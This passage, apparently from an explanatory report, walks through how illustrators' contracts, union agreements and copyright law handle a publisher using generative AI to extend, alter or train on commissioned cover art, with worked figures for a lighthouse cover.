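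The publisher's brief includes an AI-generated lighthouse. The illustrator normally guarantees that her work is original, but the agreement exempts pictures based on material the publisher supplies. The publisher also guarantees that it has permission to use that material and covers her costs if someone sues. If the publisher rejects the finished cover, it pays 60 per cent of the fee, or £720, and the rights return to her except where the work is based on the publisher's visuals. If she has closely redrawn the lighthouse, she may therefore find it hard to sell the rejected picture to someone else.

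The publisher can ask for changes while the illustrator is working. She can charge extra if the publisher changes the brief, and she can refuse changes that would turn the work into a different job.

After delivery, the publisher wants a wider image. The front cover measures 129 by 198 millimetres. A square audiobook cover of the same height would need another 69 millimetres of width, so Generative Expand would generate 35 per cent of the image. A wraparound cover with a 25-millimetre spine would be 283 millimetres wide, and the tool would generate 54 per cent of it. Either would take a designer a few minutes.

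| What the publisher wants | AOI agreement | With Jacky Winter's terms added |
|---|---|---|
| A square version for the audiobook | Needs a further licence | Also needs written permission to extend it with AI |
| A wraparound for the same paperback | Needs a further licence, since she licensed only the front | Also needs written permission to extend it with AI |
| A gull removed from the sky | Unclear | Needs written permission if an AI tool removes it |
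| The layered source file | Her choice, for a fee | The same |
| A matching cover for the sequel, generated from this one | Needs a licence if the publisher copies her picture to make it | Also bars training on it |

It is unclear whether the publisher may remove the gull, because the agreement forbids changes to the "original Artwork" without consent, and that could mean only the painting or file she made, not the publisher's copy. British law gives her a separate right to object to a distortion that harms her reputation. Removing the gull wouldn't harm it, but adding a generated corpse to the rocks might. Publishers often ask artists to waive this right, and American law doesn't give it to book-cover artists.

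Her power to refuse depends mostly on having kept the copyright. If she had sold it, the publisher could extend the lighthouse, repaint it or train a model on it, unless the contract prohibited it. A licence limited to named uses protects her fairly well even if it doesn't mention AI, because the publisher needs her permission for the audiobook whichever tool it uses. She then has to agree a price, and the agreement requires only that both sides negotiate in good faith.

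The novelist may also have a say. Under the Authors Guild's clause, a human designer may use AI as a tool on the cover if the designer controls the result and it "substantially comprises human creation". The front cover easily meets this standard. A wraparound that is 54 per cent generated sky and sea might not, so a careful publisher would ask the author before printing it.

These contract clauses are harder to enforce than to draft. The illustrator may see her lighthouse, extended, on the sequel's cover in a bookshop, but she has little chance of proving that the cover began with an upload of her work. The labels Photoshop now adds on export could help if the publisher posts the file with them intact.

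### Artists with an employer

Staff artists can bargain collectively, but they have won less on AI than the illustrators' clauses ask for. The Animation Guild represents animators, designers and other artists at many Hollywood studios. According to Perkins Coie's *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks*, the guild's agreement with the studios, which members ratified in late 2024, lacks the limits it sought on training AI with pictures that artists make on the job. The agreement also doesn't let artists refuse to use generative AI, a right Hollywood's writers had won a year earlier.

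A studio can therefore train a model on a staff artist's character designs and then require the artist to work with it. The studio owns the designs as the employer, so the artist can't object on copyright grounds either. The agreement doesn't cover every studio, including Pixar. It expires in 2027, when the Guild can raise both issues again.

The Guild was asking studios to give up rights they already had, while a freelancer starts out owning her pictures and only has to avoid giving too much away. This explains the result, even though a union should be stronger than a lone freelancer. The freelancer's weakness is that a client can go elsewhere.

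### What commissioners want

The agency Jacky Winter acknowledges that a generated image gives an illustrator quicker and clearer direction than a sketch, and helps an art director sell the idea to a customer who struggles to picture it. But the agency objects that such a tight brief leaves the artist little to invent. Hannah Albrektson, a Swedish illustrator and children's author, told Azernews that companies now generate images themselves and bring in people only at the end. She lost magazine, advertising and packaging jobs first.

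Cost matters most for small projects. A £1,200 cover adds 40 pence to each copy of a book that sells 3,000, and £4 to each copy of one that sells 300. The Authors Guild accepts a similar argument about audiobooks, conceding that some books would not have one without AI. For a book with very small sales, a generated cover may replace a stock photograph or a template rather than an illustrator's work. Cost is a much weaker excuse for generating the cover of a bestseller.

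AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection*, however, found that some illustrators had a good year because clients wanted work that looked handmade. It is based on conversations with agents and artists at the end of 2025, so the evidence is anecdotal and comes from people with an interest in reporting such demand. A fashion for visible brushstrokes also helps painters more than illustrators who draw clean vector icons. The *AI & Creativity Report 2026* from D&AD, the British design and advertising body, draws on the views of 197 creative leaders and warns against adopting AI while neglecting the people who make it useful. Shutterstock's studio business sponsored the report.

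The publisher Hachette won dismissal of an artist's claims over its allegedly AI-made covers, so a cover that merely resembles earlier work may be fairly safe. The greater risk is that a publisher may be unable to stop others from reusing a generated image. The US Copyright Office treats a picture made by prompting alone as having no copyright owner. Britain's 1988 rule on computer-generated works may give the publisher a copyright, but how it applies to image generators is unclear. A commissioned painting comes with a copyright the publisher can license exclusively and a named illustrator who guarantees that the work is original. That guarantee is worth only as much as a freelancer can pay, but the publisher can also ask her how she made the picture.
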